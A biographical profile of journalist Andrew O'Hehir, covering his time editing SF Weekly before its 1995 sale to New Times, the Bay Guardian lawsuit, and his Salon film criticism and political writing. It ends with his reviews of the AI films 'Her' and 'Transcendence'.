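# Andrew O'Hehir's career: from film critic to executive editor of Salon

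## Early career and the sale of SF Weekly

Andrew O'Hehir is an American journalist and critic who has worked for the online magazine Salon since 1997 and is now one of its executive editors. Before that, O'Hehir edited SF Weekly, a free San Francisco newspaper, until a chain from Phoenix, Arizona, bought it early in 1995 and dismissed O'Hehir. They also worked as an editor at SPIN, a music magazine, at some point before Salon. At Salon they covered film and the arts for many years and later turned to politics and international relations. Their newer author biography at Salon, which the writer normally supplies or approves, also lists three produced plays, a forthcoming family memoir, and work for the New York Times, the Washington Post and Sight and Sound.

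David Talbot and a handful of colleagues left the San Francisco Examiner in 1995 to start Salon, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Surfing the Web for Soul*. Salon's outlook is liberal. SF Weekly was an alternative weekly, an older kind of publication. Alternative weeklies are free city newspapers, paid for by advertising, that mix local reporting, arts coverage and listings.

### From music calendar to newspaper

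The fullest account of SF Weekly around the time of the sale is AlterNet's *Alternative Weeklies, Inc*. The article was written for the left-wing magazine In These Times about seven months after the purchase, which puts it in the second half of 1995. The April 2000 date on AlterNet's page is the date of its copy. The article is openly hostile to the chain and relies on people who had left the paper. Neither of the chain's two owners gave useful comment; one cut a telephone interview short and the other never called back.

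SF Weekly started in the early 1980s as Music Calendar, a free sheet of concert listings later called Calendar. Columbia Journalism Review puts the founding in the mid-1980s. Scott Price, a co-founder and part-time musician, launched it as SF Weekly in 1989. By the time of the sale it had a circulation of 60,000 and made a small profit.

Price was trying to catch up with the San Francisco Bay Guardian, which Bruce Brugmann had founded in 1966 and still ran as a crusading left-wing paper with a close interest in City Hall. The Stranger's *The Great Left Coast Newspaper War* (2010) reports that the Guardian had more than 90 staff and revenues of around $8 million a year in the 1990s. SF Weekly had about 30 people, including delivery drivers, when its entire staff met in January 1995. It never caught up with its rival, though AlterNet credits it with pushing the Guardian to court readers in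 their twenties.

O'Hehir described the SF Weekly of those years in Salon's *The Backpage.com sex trafficking scandal, the death of the alt-weekly and me* (2018). The paper argued for same-sex marriage a decade before the subject reached mainstream politics, and O'Hehir conservatively estimated that about a third of its readers were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. The paper also agreed to run Dan Savage's sex-advice column, in which Savage at first wanted correspondents to address him with an anti-gay slur. As a result, O'Hehir spent an afternoon being instructed about homophobia at the offices of GLAAD, a gay media-advocacy group.

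Shortly after the sale, O'Hehir told AlterNet's reporter that the paper's purpose had been "speaking to and from San Francisco subcultures and from them to the mainstream." The reporter accepted this as a fair description of the old SF Weekly but conceded that the paper had often been more interested in arty posturing.

### The purchase

The buyer, New Times, also had radical origins. Michael Lacey helped start its first paper in 1970 with an antiwar group at Arizona State University. In 1977 Lacey and Jim Larkin, who handled the business side, collected enough proxy votes from other shareholders to take control. They developed a formula of long cover stories, extensive entertainment coverage and exhaustive listings. Starting in 1983, they borrowed heavily to buy weeklies in Denver, Miami, Dallas and Houston, where they used the same formula.

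On April 13, 1994, SF Weekly ran a cover story by the freelance writer Hannah Nordhaus about the chain that later bought the paper. She likened the chain to Wal-Mart.

O'Hehir traces the sale to a hotel bar in Boston that summer, during the annual conference of the alternative weeklies' trade association. Lacey and Jack Shafer, then editor of Washington's City Paper, were at the table. O'Hehir joked that SF Weekly was for unemployed graduate students who wore black and avoided daylight, and for people whose bands were too cool to get signed. In the Salon essay, he concludes that Lacey "evidently" decided then and there to buy the paper, thinking San Francisco deserved a weekly for other sorts of people.

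Lacey partly supported this story in 2008, when he testified that he had "wanted to kill" O'Hehir, whom he described as a member of a "snotty upper-class elite" courting a shrinking audience of underemployed graduate students and disaffected radicals. But his chain had already bought its way into four cities, and the paper's owner was tired of running second, so Lacey hardly needed an insult as a reason to buy. The joke probably affected his opinion of O'Hehir more than his interest in the newspaper.

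O'Hehir's memory of the remark also shifted. In 2010 they told a reporter for The Stranger that they had never pushed for the readership Lacey described, and suggested that Lacey had made them into a "straw man." Eight years later O'Hehir apologised to the reporter in print, because on reflection the words sounded very much like something they would say. They still objected to describing the audience as "increasingly small."

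AlterNet's text dates the sale only loosely, saying that Price was ready to sell "by 1994." Other records place it in early 1995. *Lacey* (Redmond, 2008) reported courtroom testimony that Lacey announced the purchase at a staff meeting in January 1995, and The Stranger gives the same month. *Consider the Alternative* (Vane, 1998), a profile of New Times for American Journalism Review, also dates the chain's purchase of its San Francisco paper to 1995. O'Hehir says the announcement came a full month before the deal closed, which would put the closing around February.

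Neither side disclosed the price. Former staff members estimated it at $1.2 million to $1.4 million. In his essay, O'Hehir puts it at $1.3 million, barely half of it in cash. He may have been one of the former staff members behind the earlier estimate, so the two figures may not be independent. New Times had paid $3 million for the Dallas paper and $2.75 million for the Houston paper.

At the January meeting, four New Times executives walked into the loft office in cowboy boots. Lacey, swearing freely, disparaged the neighbourhood and the staff's writing, and threw a copy of the Bay Guardian on the floor. He also said SF Weekly would stop making political endorsements, cover City Hall less and run longer investigations.

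The sale closed a month after it was announced, so O'Hehir's staff stayed in charge for four more issues, in which they portrayed themselves as scruffy radicals about to be displaced by soulless corporate outsiders. O'Hehir now calls this self-indulgent. By the staff's account, New Times learned from the episode and never again announced a purchase so far ahead of taking control.

### What New Times changed

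The new owners redesigned SF Weekly to match their other papers and dropped its editorial page, ending its tradition of endorsing candidates. They forced out O'Hehir along with the senior editor Vince Bielski, the special projects editor Karen Croft and the entertainment columnist Michael Fox. Shafer, who had been at the table in Boston, became editor and filled other key jobs with people from out of town. O'Hehir remembered Lacey swaggering around the offices in the weeks after the purchase, and told AlterNet's reporter, "He likes to be confrontational. He's always testing your manhood."

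O'Hehir had an obvious reason to think poorly of the new paper, and so did Bielski, who called its work "fearful journalism" and said that Shafer dismissed anything resembling a social movement. Larry Bush is a more useful witness, because New Times had hired him. Bush, a political columnist who had worked for a former mayor, lasted three months. He said that editors cut nearly all the references to the mayor's wife, a banking executive, from his long feature on the 1995 mayoral race, on the grounds that she wasn't a candidate. Almost all of San Francisco's political commentators considered her a major influence on her husband. Bush complained that the editors did not understand the city's politics and were producing "an airline magazine" that anyone could read anywhere.

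Shafer answered that SF Weekly had at last become a real newspaper, one that practised "literary journalism." He pointed to Ellen McGarrahan's cover story on safety violations by the huge ships that sail into San Francisco Bay. Bush agreed that it was a strong local piece but called it an exception among covers on orchid smuggling and Linda McCartney's frozen vegetarian meals.

Editors at other papers thought well of the chain. Ray Hartmann, who owned and edited the Riverfront Times in St. Louis, thought the writing in its papers was extremely good. John Raeside of the East Bay Express called them tough and focused on local politics. He conceded that an independent paper would probably be livelier, but argued that financial weakness also compromises a paper's journalism, and that a rich buyer who rescues a weak paper deserves applause.

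Later accounts support the defenders more than AlterNet's article suggests. By 1998 John Mecklin had replaced Shafer as editor, and he told Vane that the paper built deeply reported stories around character and plot, the way people tell stories to each other. Vane reported that the chain had won many state and national awards, but also that former staff described story quotas and sudden firings. When SF Weekly's owners stopped publishing it in 2021, Joe Eskenazi, who wrote for the paper between 2007 and 2015, wrote in Mission Local that its golden era ran from the 1990s to the early or mid-2000s, a period mostly under New Times ownership. He described its speciality as the long, exhaustively reported cover story.

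That doesn't answer O'Hehir's objection, because a paper can get better at investigations while it stops speaking for the subcultures it came from. Lacey wanted that trade. He testified in 2008 that the Bay Guardian was obsessed with the small details of City Hall, while the city was full of young people who didn't vote and had no interest in politics. Those readers, he said, came to SF Weekly (Redmond, 2008, *Mike Lacey ducks the big ones*).

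### The lawsuit and the 2018 essay

Lacey was on the stand because the Bay Guardian had sued, alleging that SF Weekly had sold advertising below cost to injure a competitor, which California law forbids. The chain more or less admitted the below-cost sales, so the case depended on intent, which made the January 1995 meeting important. O'Hehir went back to San Francisco to testify. The jury heard testimony that Lacey had spoken of "deep pockets" and promised to "bury the Bay Guardian."

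O'Hehir was not an ideal witness, since he had been dismissed and was testifying for the Guardian, and Redmond, who reported the testimony, was the Guardian's executive editor. But two former colleagues from the business side, Carrie Fisher and Jennifer Lopez, gave much the same account under oath. Lacey denied or could not recall most of the remarks, then conceded that he might have talked about becoming "the only game in town." On the remark about deep pockets, he supposed that anything was possible. The chain's lawyer compared the speech to a coach firing up the team, and the Guardian's lawyer replied that the team had soon been disbanded.

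The jury found for the Guardian. The judgment was $16 million, more than ten times what New Times had paid for SF Weekly, and with interest it exceeded $21 million by 2010. Law360's *Guardian Trumps SF Weekly In Predatory Pricing Appeal* reports that an appeals court upheld most of it, and the parties settled in 2011, according to Beaujon (2013). O'Hehir, who had little enthusiasm for the fight by then, told The Stranger that Brugmann and Lacey were "the last two tyrant-osaurs," still fighting over print advertising after the business had collapsed.

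O'Hehir wrote the Salon essay in April 2018, the week federal prosecutors unveiled a 93-count indictment against Lacey, Larkin and others over Backpage.com. Lacey and Larkin had started the classified advertising site in 2004 and kept it after selling their newspapers. The indictment alleged that some of the site's advertisements concealed the sex trafficking of children.

Much of the essay is comic, and O'Hehir says they bear no grudge over the firing, since the paper was Lacey's to run. The tone becomes more serious when O'Hehir discusses the Backpage case. Alternative weeklies, including SF Weekly, had always carried sex advertisements in their back pages, and O'Hehir admits to having drawn a salary from that money without thinking much about it. O'Hehir hopes that everyone involved was a consenting adult but cannot be sure. This is a harsher judgment of the old SF Weekly than anything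 O'Hehir said in 1995, when the complaint was all about what the new owners had ruined.

In *A farewell to SF Weekly*, which 48 Hills published after the paper closed in 2021, a later editor of SF Weekly said they had learned more about the paper from O'Hehir's essay than from working there.

### "Editor" or "founding editor"

O'Hehir's author notes give different titles and dates for the job at SF Weekly. In an older Salon note, which Truthout also carries, O'Hehir "was editor" in the mid-1990s. In the newer note, and in another Salon version of it that differs mainly in the current job title, O'Hehir was "founding editor" in the early 1990s.

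The older wording has much better support. According to O'Hehir's essay, they were the editor by the summer of 1994, and AlterNet, Redmond and The Stranger all describe them as editor when New Times arrived. Only the note supports "founding". SF Weekly took its name in 1989, and AlterNet says Price then ran it with "a succession of editors", but doesn't say who came first. O'Hehir may have joined early enough to claim a share in creating the paper, but the essay, an obvious place to mention this, calls them simply the editor. Old mastheads would settle the matter, but the later editor who wrote in 48 Hills said that nothing from before 1995 seemed to survive anywhere.

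The SPIN job is even harder to date. The notes describe O'Hehir as "previously an editor" there, without giving dates or duties. He may have held the job in the two years or so between his dismissal from SF Weekly and his start at Salon in 1997, or before his time in San Francisco.

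## Film criticism at Salon

O'Hehir's author notes date the connection with Salon to 1997 but do not describe the first job there. An undated masthead, Salon's *staff*, probably comes from around the 2000 presidential campaign, since it includes an editor for "Politics 2000." It lists 23 contributing writers separately from the staff writers, and they include O'Hehir, Christopher Hitchens, Camille Paglia and Garrison Keillor. The arts section had its own staff writer, Stephanie Zacharek. The health editor, Karen Croft, was presumably the same Karen Croft whom New Times had forced out of SF Weekly along with O'Hehir.

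Some of O'Hehir's early work was about books. Salon's *The book of the century* (2001), a two-part essay on J.R.R. Tolkien published that June, is built around one scholar's defence of *The Lord of the Rings* as a modern masterpiece. It opens in 1997 with a journalist saying "Dear oh dear" when a colleague, a London reporter, tells them that a readers' poll had voted it the greatest book of the century.

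Stephanie Zacharek was Salon's lead film critic from 2004 until she left in 2010, according to TheWrap's *Stephanie Zacharek Replacing Scott Foundas as Village Voice Critic*. So O'Hehir was not the lead critic in those years, and specialised in small releases. Zacharek's farewell piece ran on April 8, 2010, according to the blog post *From Aydlette to Zacharek and All Seitz In-Between* (2010). By that October O'Hehir was reviewing a big Disney film, and probably took on more of the mainstream releases after she left.

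Salon's bylines don't show when a writer held a staff job, because the site adds later job titles to old articles. For example, two pieces that O'Hehir published a day apart in October 2010 carry the labels "Executive Editor" and "Acting Editor in Chief."

### Beyond the Multiplex

O'Hehir's column on small releases, Beyond the Multiplex, was running by 2004. When it returned from a break in February 2005, he wrote in Salon's *Beyond the Multiplex* (2005) that it covered foreign films, very small American ones, documentaries, "disreputable horror flicks" and whatever else came from distributors who worked out of their apartments. The column was meant to run every couple of weeks, but it was weekly by April 2006.

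The February 2005 column covered a French film about a temp worker who fakes a normal life, a bleak Swedish drama, a comedy from Bhutan, a Chilean film about the 1973 coup and a documentary about the children of sex workers in Calcutta. O'Hehir had little hope for American independent film, thinking its directors increasingly made either emotionless genre films or "quirky little navel-gazing meditations" about their middle-class friends. But O'Hehir agreed with A.O. Scott of the New York Times that cinema in the rest of the world was close to a golden age. Readers who lived far from the few cinemas that showed such films could watch them on DVD.

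The column also covered the film business. O'Hehir's list of ten overlooked films, *Beyond the Multiplex: The best of 2005* (O'Hehir, 2005), begins with the distributor Eamonn Bowles complaining that films are no longer judged mainly on artistic merit in a crowded market obsessed with deals. In April 2006, *Beyond the Multiplex* (O'Hehir, 2006) reported that Michael Haneke's *Caché* had taken a "surprising" $3.5 million and that the Dardenne brothers' *L'Enfant* had just passed $250,000. The column ran interviews as well, including one with David Cronenberg in September 2007 that came with a podcast (O'Hehir, 2007).

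With audiences that small, much of the job was persuading people to watch difficult films. The main review in April 2006 was of Cristi Puiu's *The Death of Mr. Lazarescu*, a Romanian film in which a sick, lonely alcoholic is passed between Bucharest hospitals for a night. Its marketers were selling it as a comedy. O'Hehir called that "imaginative to say the least" and warned readers that the first 15 minutes had no music, hardly any editing and no sign of a story.

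O'Hehir based his case for the film on its fairness to the doctors and nurses. He pointed out that none of them is evil or incompetent. A bus accident has swamped the hospitals, and anyone would rather flirt or plan a vacation than treat an old drunk whose chances are poor. He promised no uplifting ending, but found the film's clarity "almost as exhilarating as it is depressing."

Politics was already part of the column. The same instalment recommended *Sir! No Sir!*, David Zeiger's documentary about American soldiers who turned against the Vietnam War. O'Hehir embraced Zeiger's argument that the United States withdrew largely because its troops would no longer fight, and accused the then president and vice president of promoting a fictitious history of the war. O'Hehir added that nobody who had missed the early 1970s could understand how unstable America had been, when economic and social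 collapse seemed a constant danger. Four years later, Disney released a sunlit film set in the same period.

### The "Secretariat" dispute

In April 2010, as newspapers were laying off film critics, O'Hehir wrote an essay urging critics to stop lamenting the death of their profession. Film Festival Secrets' *Movie critics* (2010) quotes the essay's main claim, that criticism is "a kind of performance" and is nothing unless it is funny, lively and engaging. The blog Critics at Large, introducing Green's response in *Is Film Criticism Dead?* (2010), objected that this was easier to say for someone who still had a paid job as a critic. The objection was fair, but O'Hehir's review of *Secretariat* that October showed that he meant what he said about performance.

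*Secretariat*, directed by Randall Wallace, is about Penny Chenery (Diane Lane), a Denver housewife who takes over her family's Virginia horse farm and owns the colt that won the 1973 Triple Crown, the three most prestigious American races for three-year-olds. In Salon's *"Secretariat": A gorgeous, creepy American myth* (2010), O'Hehir reported enjoying the film immensely and praised Lane's performance and the filming of the races, but also called it "master-race propaganda almost worthy of Leni Riefenstahl," who made films for the Nazis. O'Hehir thought it presented the American past as the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement then at its height, would like to imagine it.

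O'Hehir pointed out that the story runs from 1969 to 1973, but nobody says "Vietnam" or "Nixon," and the film treats a daughter's antiwar activism as a cute phase. Chenery is white, rich and the owner of possibly the fastest horse ever, yet the film asks the audience to cheer for her as an underdog. O'Hehir counted only two nonwhite characters with lines. One is Pancho Martin, the rival horse's trainer, whom the film portrays as a swarthy, boastful villain. The other is Eddie, a Black groom who sings, dances, loves Jesus and defers to his employer. The film opens with the Book of Job and closes with a hymn, and Wallace had spoken of wanting to reach people with "middle-American values." O'Hehir concluded that the film was a comforting allegory in which the real America has been there all along and its admirers can get it back.

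Roger Ebert of the Chicago Sun-Times, probably the best-known film critic in the country, answered O'Hehir's review on his blog within a day. Ebert was a close friend of William Nack, who wrote the book the film was based on, and had disclosed the friendship in his own favourable review. Movie Mom's *Ebert on O'Hehir's 'Conspiracy Theory' About the Christian Director of 'Secretariat'* (2010) quotes Ebert as admiring O'Hehir but finding his review "so bizarre I cannot allow it to pass unnoticed."

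Much of Ebert's rebuttal was mockery, but he also seriously objected that a film isn't wicked for leaving out subjects it isn't about. Plenty of innocent films set in the 1970s ignore Vietnam and Watergate. Ebert also thought O'Hehir had misdescribed the film. When the daughter tells Chenery that she is devoting herself to the antiwar movement, Chenery answers that people must do what they feel is right, a line unlikely to appear in right-wing propaganda. Chenery also gets the horse through knowledge rather than luck. She wants to lose the coin toss that decides which foal she gets, because she understands breeding better than the millionaire on the other side.

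On race, Ebert pointed out that Eddie Sweat was a real groom, that looking after Secretariat was the greatest achievement of his life, and that in the film he helps form Chenery's judgment. Ebert, a liberal, held middle-American values himself and refused to concede that they belonged to the Tea Party.

O'Hehir replied on October 8 in Salon's *Ebert attacks my "Secretariat" review* (2010). O'Hehir admitted that the review was "willfully hyperbolic," meant to be funny and to make people look afresh at a formulaic sports movie, but defended its substance. O'Hehir argued that the most effective propaganda shows an idealised version of normal life and so makes one view of the world seem natural. Such propaganda needs no soldiers or slogans, and the director needn't intend it. O'Hehir called the war's absence from the film "a suggestive fact," not an indictment, and said the review had criticised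 the groom as a fictional character and said nothing about the real Sweat.

O'Hehir's best point was that the filmmakers had taken Martin, the one character who seemed faintly foreign, and made him despicable. Reporters who covered the 1973 races had described the real trainer as neither talkative nor boastful, and said he had no particular quarrel with Chenery. O'Hehir asked whether the portrayal was an accident, an aesthetic choice or "a lazy and coded shortcut."

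This is better evidence than the silence about Vietnam, because every film leaves out most of history, but changing Martin took a deliberate decision. Ebert replied that a man may look like Martin without being a villain, but he didn't address the invented behaviour. The film wasn't strict about facts elsewhere either. The Los Angeles Times' *Movie review* (2010), which recommended it as a fairy tale, noted that the credits call it "suggested by" Nack's book rather than the usual "based on." But a sports film needs an opponent, and the rival horse's trainer was the obvious candidate whatever his background. The change shows that the filmmakers used a stereotype, but not that they were making a political myth.

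A bigger problem with O'Hehir's definition of propaganda is that, as O'Hehir conceded, it would cover a very large proportion of Hollywood movies, so it can't justify singling out *Secretariat* for comparison with Riefenstahl. The reply also offered a calmer version of the review, in which the film is a prettied-up picture of the early 1970s for the family-values audience and "pretty much" crap. O'Hehir said this was more or less the original argument, but the calmer version leaves out race, which was what made the original so inflammatory.

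Ebert replied graciously that he understood the points and had thought similar things about other films, but hadn't read the review as satire. He joked that it helped to define what the review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes considers "positive."

Other readers were less forgiving. Decent Films' *The Palin-ing of Secretariat* attributed the review to the "obsessive fury of a political junkie" who was too angry about the coming November elections to enjoy a film about a nice lady with a fast horse. Movie Mom claimed that O'Hehir had inferred an agenda simply because the director was a Christian, which ignores most of the review. On October 11 the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh spent ten minutes attacking the review on air, and Salon posted the recording in *Rush Limbaugh hates our review of "Secretariat"* (2010).

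The most useful comment came from Chenery's youngest son, John Tweedy, who had lived through the events. Tweedy (2010) wrote on Ebert's blog that O'Hehir was right about the forced cheerfulness. He said his parents' marriage was more broken than the film shows, and the children were more alienated and countercultural. He was grateful for the film's tact, so he was hardly a neutral judge of it. But he also recalled that his mother had worked hard in 1973 to present herself as a wholesome wife and mother, because she knew Americans wanted one during the turmoil of Watergate and Vietnam. He thought the film offered audiences a similar escape in another period of war and division.

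That account is close to the comforting allegory O'Hehir described, except that it does not involve the Tea Party. If Tweedy is right, much of the myth was almost forty years old when Disney filmed it, and Chenery had helped create it. O'Hehir was right to see a myth, but he had much less evidence for connecting it to the politics of 2010.

### Later reviews

O'Hehir didn't have to look hard for the politics in Bong Joon-ho's *Snowpiercer*, which takes place on a train that has circled a frozen Earth for close to 15 years, with the poor packed into the rear cars and the rich living near the engine. In *"Snowpiercer": Movie of the year, at least so far* (Salon, June 2014), he called it the best action film of the year and probably the best film of any kind.

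O'Hehir admitted that the film's premise was paper-thin and its opening creaky, but he was impressed by how well the action carried the allegory. The rebels fight their way up the train car by car to capture the engine, which supplies everyone's heat, light and water, so they are literally seizing the means of production. The cars become stranger and more luxurious as they advance, and include a flower garden, a sushi bar and a classroom where the children of the elite learn to rule. Meanwhile the rebels kill and die in growing numbers, and it becomes less clear what they are fighting for. O'Hehir noted that revolutions tend to have charismatic leaders and that, historically, such revolutions usually end badly.

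O'Hehir plainly sympathised with the film's politics, remarking that in the real world, too, people call violence dangerous only when the poor use it against the rich. But they saw the film as more than a simple call to revolt, and found its greatest strength in the tragic idea that escaping a "delusional consumer paradise built on the suffering of many" would take more sacrifice than most people are willing to make. The argument is more persuasive than the one about *Secretariat*, partly because Bong had put the class war in the plot, so O'Hehir only had to explain what Bong did with it.

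Around the same time, O'Hehir reviewed *Transformers: Age of Extinction*, the fourth film in Michael Bay's series about giant robots. Salon's *Andrew O'Hehir* archive lists the review under the headline "Robot warriors of the Tea Party attack." The comparison was less eccentric than the one in 2010. In the film, a CIA chief played by Kelsey Grammer hunts down alien robots that have repeatedly saved the Earth. TheWrap's *'Transformers: Age of Extinction' Review*, by another critic, also likened the chief's talk about "aliens" to the Tea Party's talk about immigration.

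O'Hehir reviewed films steadily until late summer 2016. Rotten Tomatoes' *Andrew O'Hehir* lists 16 reviews dated between June 2 and September 2 of that year, ranging from *Suicide Squad* ("Sure, it's terrible") to a restoration of the Coen brothers' *Blood Simple*. It lists only two from 2017, when he praised *I Am Not Your Negro*, a documentary about James Baldwin, as "an enormously resonant work of cultural history." The next review listed is of Bong's *Parasite*, in December 2019.

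The most recent entry, dated March 2024, is on *Chinatown*, Roman Polanski's 1974 film about a private detective in Los Angeles. O'Hehir thinks there is a very strong case for calling it the greatest American detective film because of "its remarkable confluence of ingredients". O'Hehir may have written this well before 2024, since the site sometimes adds old reviews late. For example, four films from 2007 and 2008 appear under December 2021.

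### Work for other publications

Rotten Tomatoes also lists O'Hehir's review of *Star Wars: Episode II – Attack of the Clones* (2002) for the British film magazine *Sight and Sound*. He called the film "a forgettable and discontented tale of entropy and corruption" about a grand venture that has lost its way. He probably meant the description to apply to the *Star Wars* series as well as the film's story.

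The other outlets are known mainly from the author notes. The older note includes Elle China and the Times of London. The newer one, in Salon's *Andrew O'Hehir* archive, omits both and adds the Hollywood Reporter. Neither note lists individual articles or separates film writing from other work. The three produced plays appear only in the newer note, without titles, dates or theatres.

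## From film to politics and technology

O'Hehir was publishing political essays at least two years before they stopped reviewing films regularly. One page of Salon's archive, from mid-2014, lists seven of their pieces. Five are about film or television, including reviews of *Snowpiercer* and the *Transformers* sequel. The other two are headlined "Dick Cheney, Iraq and the ghosts of Vietnam" and "Poor, white and pissed-off in the age of inequality."

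Cheney and Vietnam had already come up in the 2006 column that recommended *Sir! No Sir!*. Even the reviews on the 2014 page have political headlines, such as the one saying that HBO's *Burning Bush* "tackles the age of Communism." O'Hehir had been writing about politics all along, but could now do so without reviewing a film.

Salon had broadened in the same way much earlier. It began with culture and criticism and moved into breaking news when Princess Diana died in 1997, the year O'Hehir arrived, according to the Associated Press report *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse* (Anthony, 2026).

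### The O'Rourke interview

A film was still the starting point for O'Hehir's telephone interview with P.J. O'Rourke in September 2015. Douglas Tirola's documentary *Drunk Stoned Brilliant Dead* tells the story of National Lampoon, a humour magazine that three former Harvard Lampoon editors founded in 1970. O'Rourke edited the magazine in the late 1970s and then made his name as a conservative humorist. The full headline of O'Hehir (2015), *P.J. O'Rourke on why Trump will collapse, Ann Coulter's a fraud*, mentions the Lampoon only after Trump and Coulter, and it doesn't mention the documentary. Near the end of the article, O'Hehir admitted that they hadn't talked about the movie all that much.

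O'Hehir still writes as a cultural critic in the introduction. He thought *Saturday Night Live* was a Lampoon offshoot "in all but name," with the same anarchic style and many of the same people. He was startled by how white and male the magazine had been, with only a handful of women and no visible people of colour among its early contributors. But he also called one of those contributors, Michael O'Donoghue, potentially among the greatest innovators in American comedy, though he doubted that anyone would try to publish some of O'Donoghue's material today.

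O'Rourke was one of the few leading humorists on the right. O'Hehir disagreed with many of his positions and thought he often made a joke when he needed an argument, but liked that he was willing to admit other people's views might be coherent. O'Hehir wrote that O'Rourke's libertarian wing barely existed any more in a Republican Party "in danger of being devoured whole by Donald Trump." He openly wondered whether they had called O'Rourke to gloat, or to find out if he understood the situation any better than they did.

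O'Hehir mainly argued that the Republican Party no longer had any consistent ideology. They told O'Rourke that they had often insisted, in a magazine with a liberal readership, that the left should respect some Republican traditions. Their examples were Edward Brooke of Massachusetts, a Black senator, and Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, the first woman to serve in both houses of Congress. O'Hehir said this tradition, sometimes called "Rockefeller Republican," was gone.

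O'Rourke missed thoughtfulness more than he missed Rockefeller, and he read out a passage by the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott about preferring the familiar to the unknown. O'Hehir conceded that the passage was hard to pick apart, and said that Edmund Burke, the founding figure of this kind of conservatism, had been right to be wary of the French Revolution, even though O'Hehir thinks beheading the king was "a good start." That remark was partly a joke, but O'Hehir had also been ambivalent about revolution in the *Snowpiercer* review.

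O'Hehir sounded most like a critic when discussing individual politicians and pundits as performers. O'Hehir suspected that Ann Coulter, a conservative commentator who had embraced Trump, was "basically a performance artist or a prankster" who had taken up extreme positions as a kind of rebranding. O'Rourke thought she promoted herself so relentlessly that her sincerity hardly mattered. Trump, O'Hehir said, had hosted a television show for ten years and was playing "a larger-than-life character that he has perfected over the years," while Senator Ted Cruz seemed tense and mean. O'Rourke had met Cruz and found him charming, but agreed that none of that charm came through on television.

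O'Rourke attributed Trump's lead to misleading polls. He argued that pollsters reached only the people who still answered the phone at dinnertime, and that those people gave the one name they could remember from a long list of candidates. He expected Trump's support to "sink under the weight of its own absurdity."

Trump won the presidency the following year. O'Hehir hadn't predicted that, but their explanation has held up much better than O'Rourke's because it treated the performance as a real political asset. It explains how Trump held an audience, but not what that audience wanted from a president, which was perhaps closer to the subject of the 2014 essay on poor white Americans.

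The two also disagreed, more gently, about why the Lampoon mattered. O'Hehir gave a political history in which the magazine's founders had an easy target in the crumbling establishment of the Nixon years, and O'Rourke later turned on liberal piety, well before "political correctness" was a common complaint. O'Rourke accepted this history but thought the magazine's style had spread through American comedy because it was cheap, an explanation that led O'Hehir to tell him, "You're a Marxist!" O'Rourke's examples were *Animal House*, which cost little and made a great deal, and *Saturday Night Live*, which filled a dead slot in the schedule for much less than an ordinary drama.

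### The political columns

Another page of Salon's archive covers roughly the second half of 2020 and early 2021, and almost everything on it is political. Of its 15 picture captions, eight mention Trump and none refers to a film. Others name Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, and Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who backed Trump's claims about the 2020 election. One caption pairs the storming of the Bastille with the attack on the US Capitol, so O'Hehir was apparently still writing about the French Revolution.

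O'Hehir's author notes show his change of subject but give no reason for it. The older note, as it appears on Truthout, mentions "many years as a film and cultural critic" but no political column. The newer note also mentions a column on international relations.

Salon, which ran that column, stopped publishing on November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections. In a farewell note, Salon said that its publishing model was "no longer sustainable." The company did not immediately say what would happen to its staff or its online archive, Anthony reported. The archive holds most of O'Hehir's work since 1997.

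### Films about artificial minds

O'Hehir's known writing about artificial intelligence consists of two film reviews, published four months apart.

The first, Salon's *Her* (2013), is about Spike Jonze's film of that name, in which a lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha. She names herself, sorts his email and becomes jealous of his ex-wife, who "has a body." O'Hehir loved the film and described its setting, a Los Angeles of about 2040, as "like a dystopia that doesn't recognize itself as such."

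O'Hehir thought the film made the question of whether Samantha counts as a person seem irrelevant, because the people around Theodore have already adjusted. His former wife is scornful, but his friend Amy is close to her own operating system and has heard of a woman having an affair with somebody else's. O'Hehir compared Theodore and Samantha to a gay or interracial couple 20 years earlier, whom some people would have considered not entirely normal. Crowds walk through the city talking to invisible companions, which O'Hehir saw as "a major social change almost no one is noticing" and found more convincing than an apocalypse.

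The change came much sooner than 2040. By 2023 people were forming attachments to chatbots, and Salon's *AI* topic page includes an article by Amanda Marcotte headlined "Bing's chatbot isn't your girlfriend." Theodore writes "handwritten letters" for strangers at a website that O'Hehir was almost surprised didn't exist, and chatbots will now also draft a love letter for anyone who asks. But people did notice the change. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, from 2026, cites a Pew Research survey in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad.

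The second review was of *Transcendence*, a film directed by Wally Pfister that O'Hehir hated. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, a scientist whose mind ends up in a supercomputer after anti-technology radicals shoot him with a radioactive bullet. O'Hehir describes Caster as becoming a greedy and petulant God once he is connected to the internet. Salon's *"Transcendence" and Hollywood's bizarre techno-idiocy* (2014) starts with the simplest explanation of why the film is bad, that Pfister was a brilliant cinematographer with nothing to say. Pfister had told an interviewer that he wanted audiences to connect with both sides of the debate, but he also asked why anyone wouldn't use technology to end pollution and heal the sick. O'Hehir answered that wanting machines to cure cancer, provided there is no downside, is barely a thought.

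O'Hehir then partly took this back. Frank Capra and John Ford weren't intellectuals either, but they engaged sincerely with the ideas in their films. *Transcendence* only pretends to, O'Hehir argued, and underneath it has a conventional story about a controlling husband and a doormat wife. Its political message is that people who distrust technology are dangerous and everyone else should go on watching and buying, since Caster's machine would have cleaned the air and water and restored sight to the blind if the radicals had left him alone. O'Hehir had used the same method in his *Secretariat* review, and he again dismissed in advance the objection that it was "just a movie." The method works better here because the film is openly about the dispute over technology, and its makers chose to give the radicals guns and Caster miracle cures.

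The rest of the review is about why Hollywood handles the internet so badly. O'Hehir complained that films from *The Net* (1995) to the James Bond film *Skyfall* treat it as a magical device that lets villains break into intelligence agencies and blow things up. The sillier hacker films of around 2000 at least showed that governments do the watching. Writing less than a year after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, O'Hehir thought people had more to fear from spies than from supervillains. He suggested that it is more flattering to imagine a jealous husband monitoring our dreams than a faceless bureaucracy.

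O'Hehir looked for a deeper explanation in the work of Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who wrote in exile in 1944 that television might turn the film industry from the leading edge of culture into a conservative force. O'Hehir thought the internet had gone further, by persuading people that they are creating something when they are only consuming it. A film can't imitate that feeling of taking part, and it reminds viewers that they are watching a manufactured story that may have an agenda, "as the Internet appears not to do."

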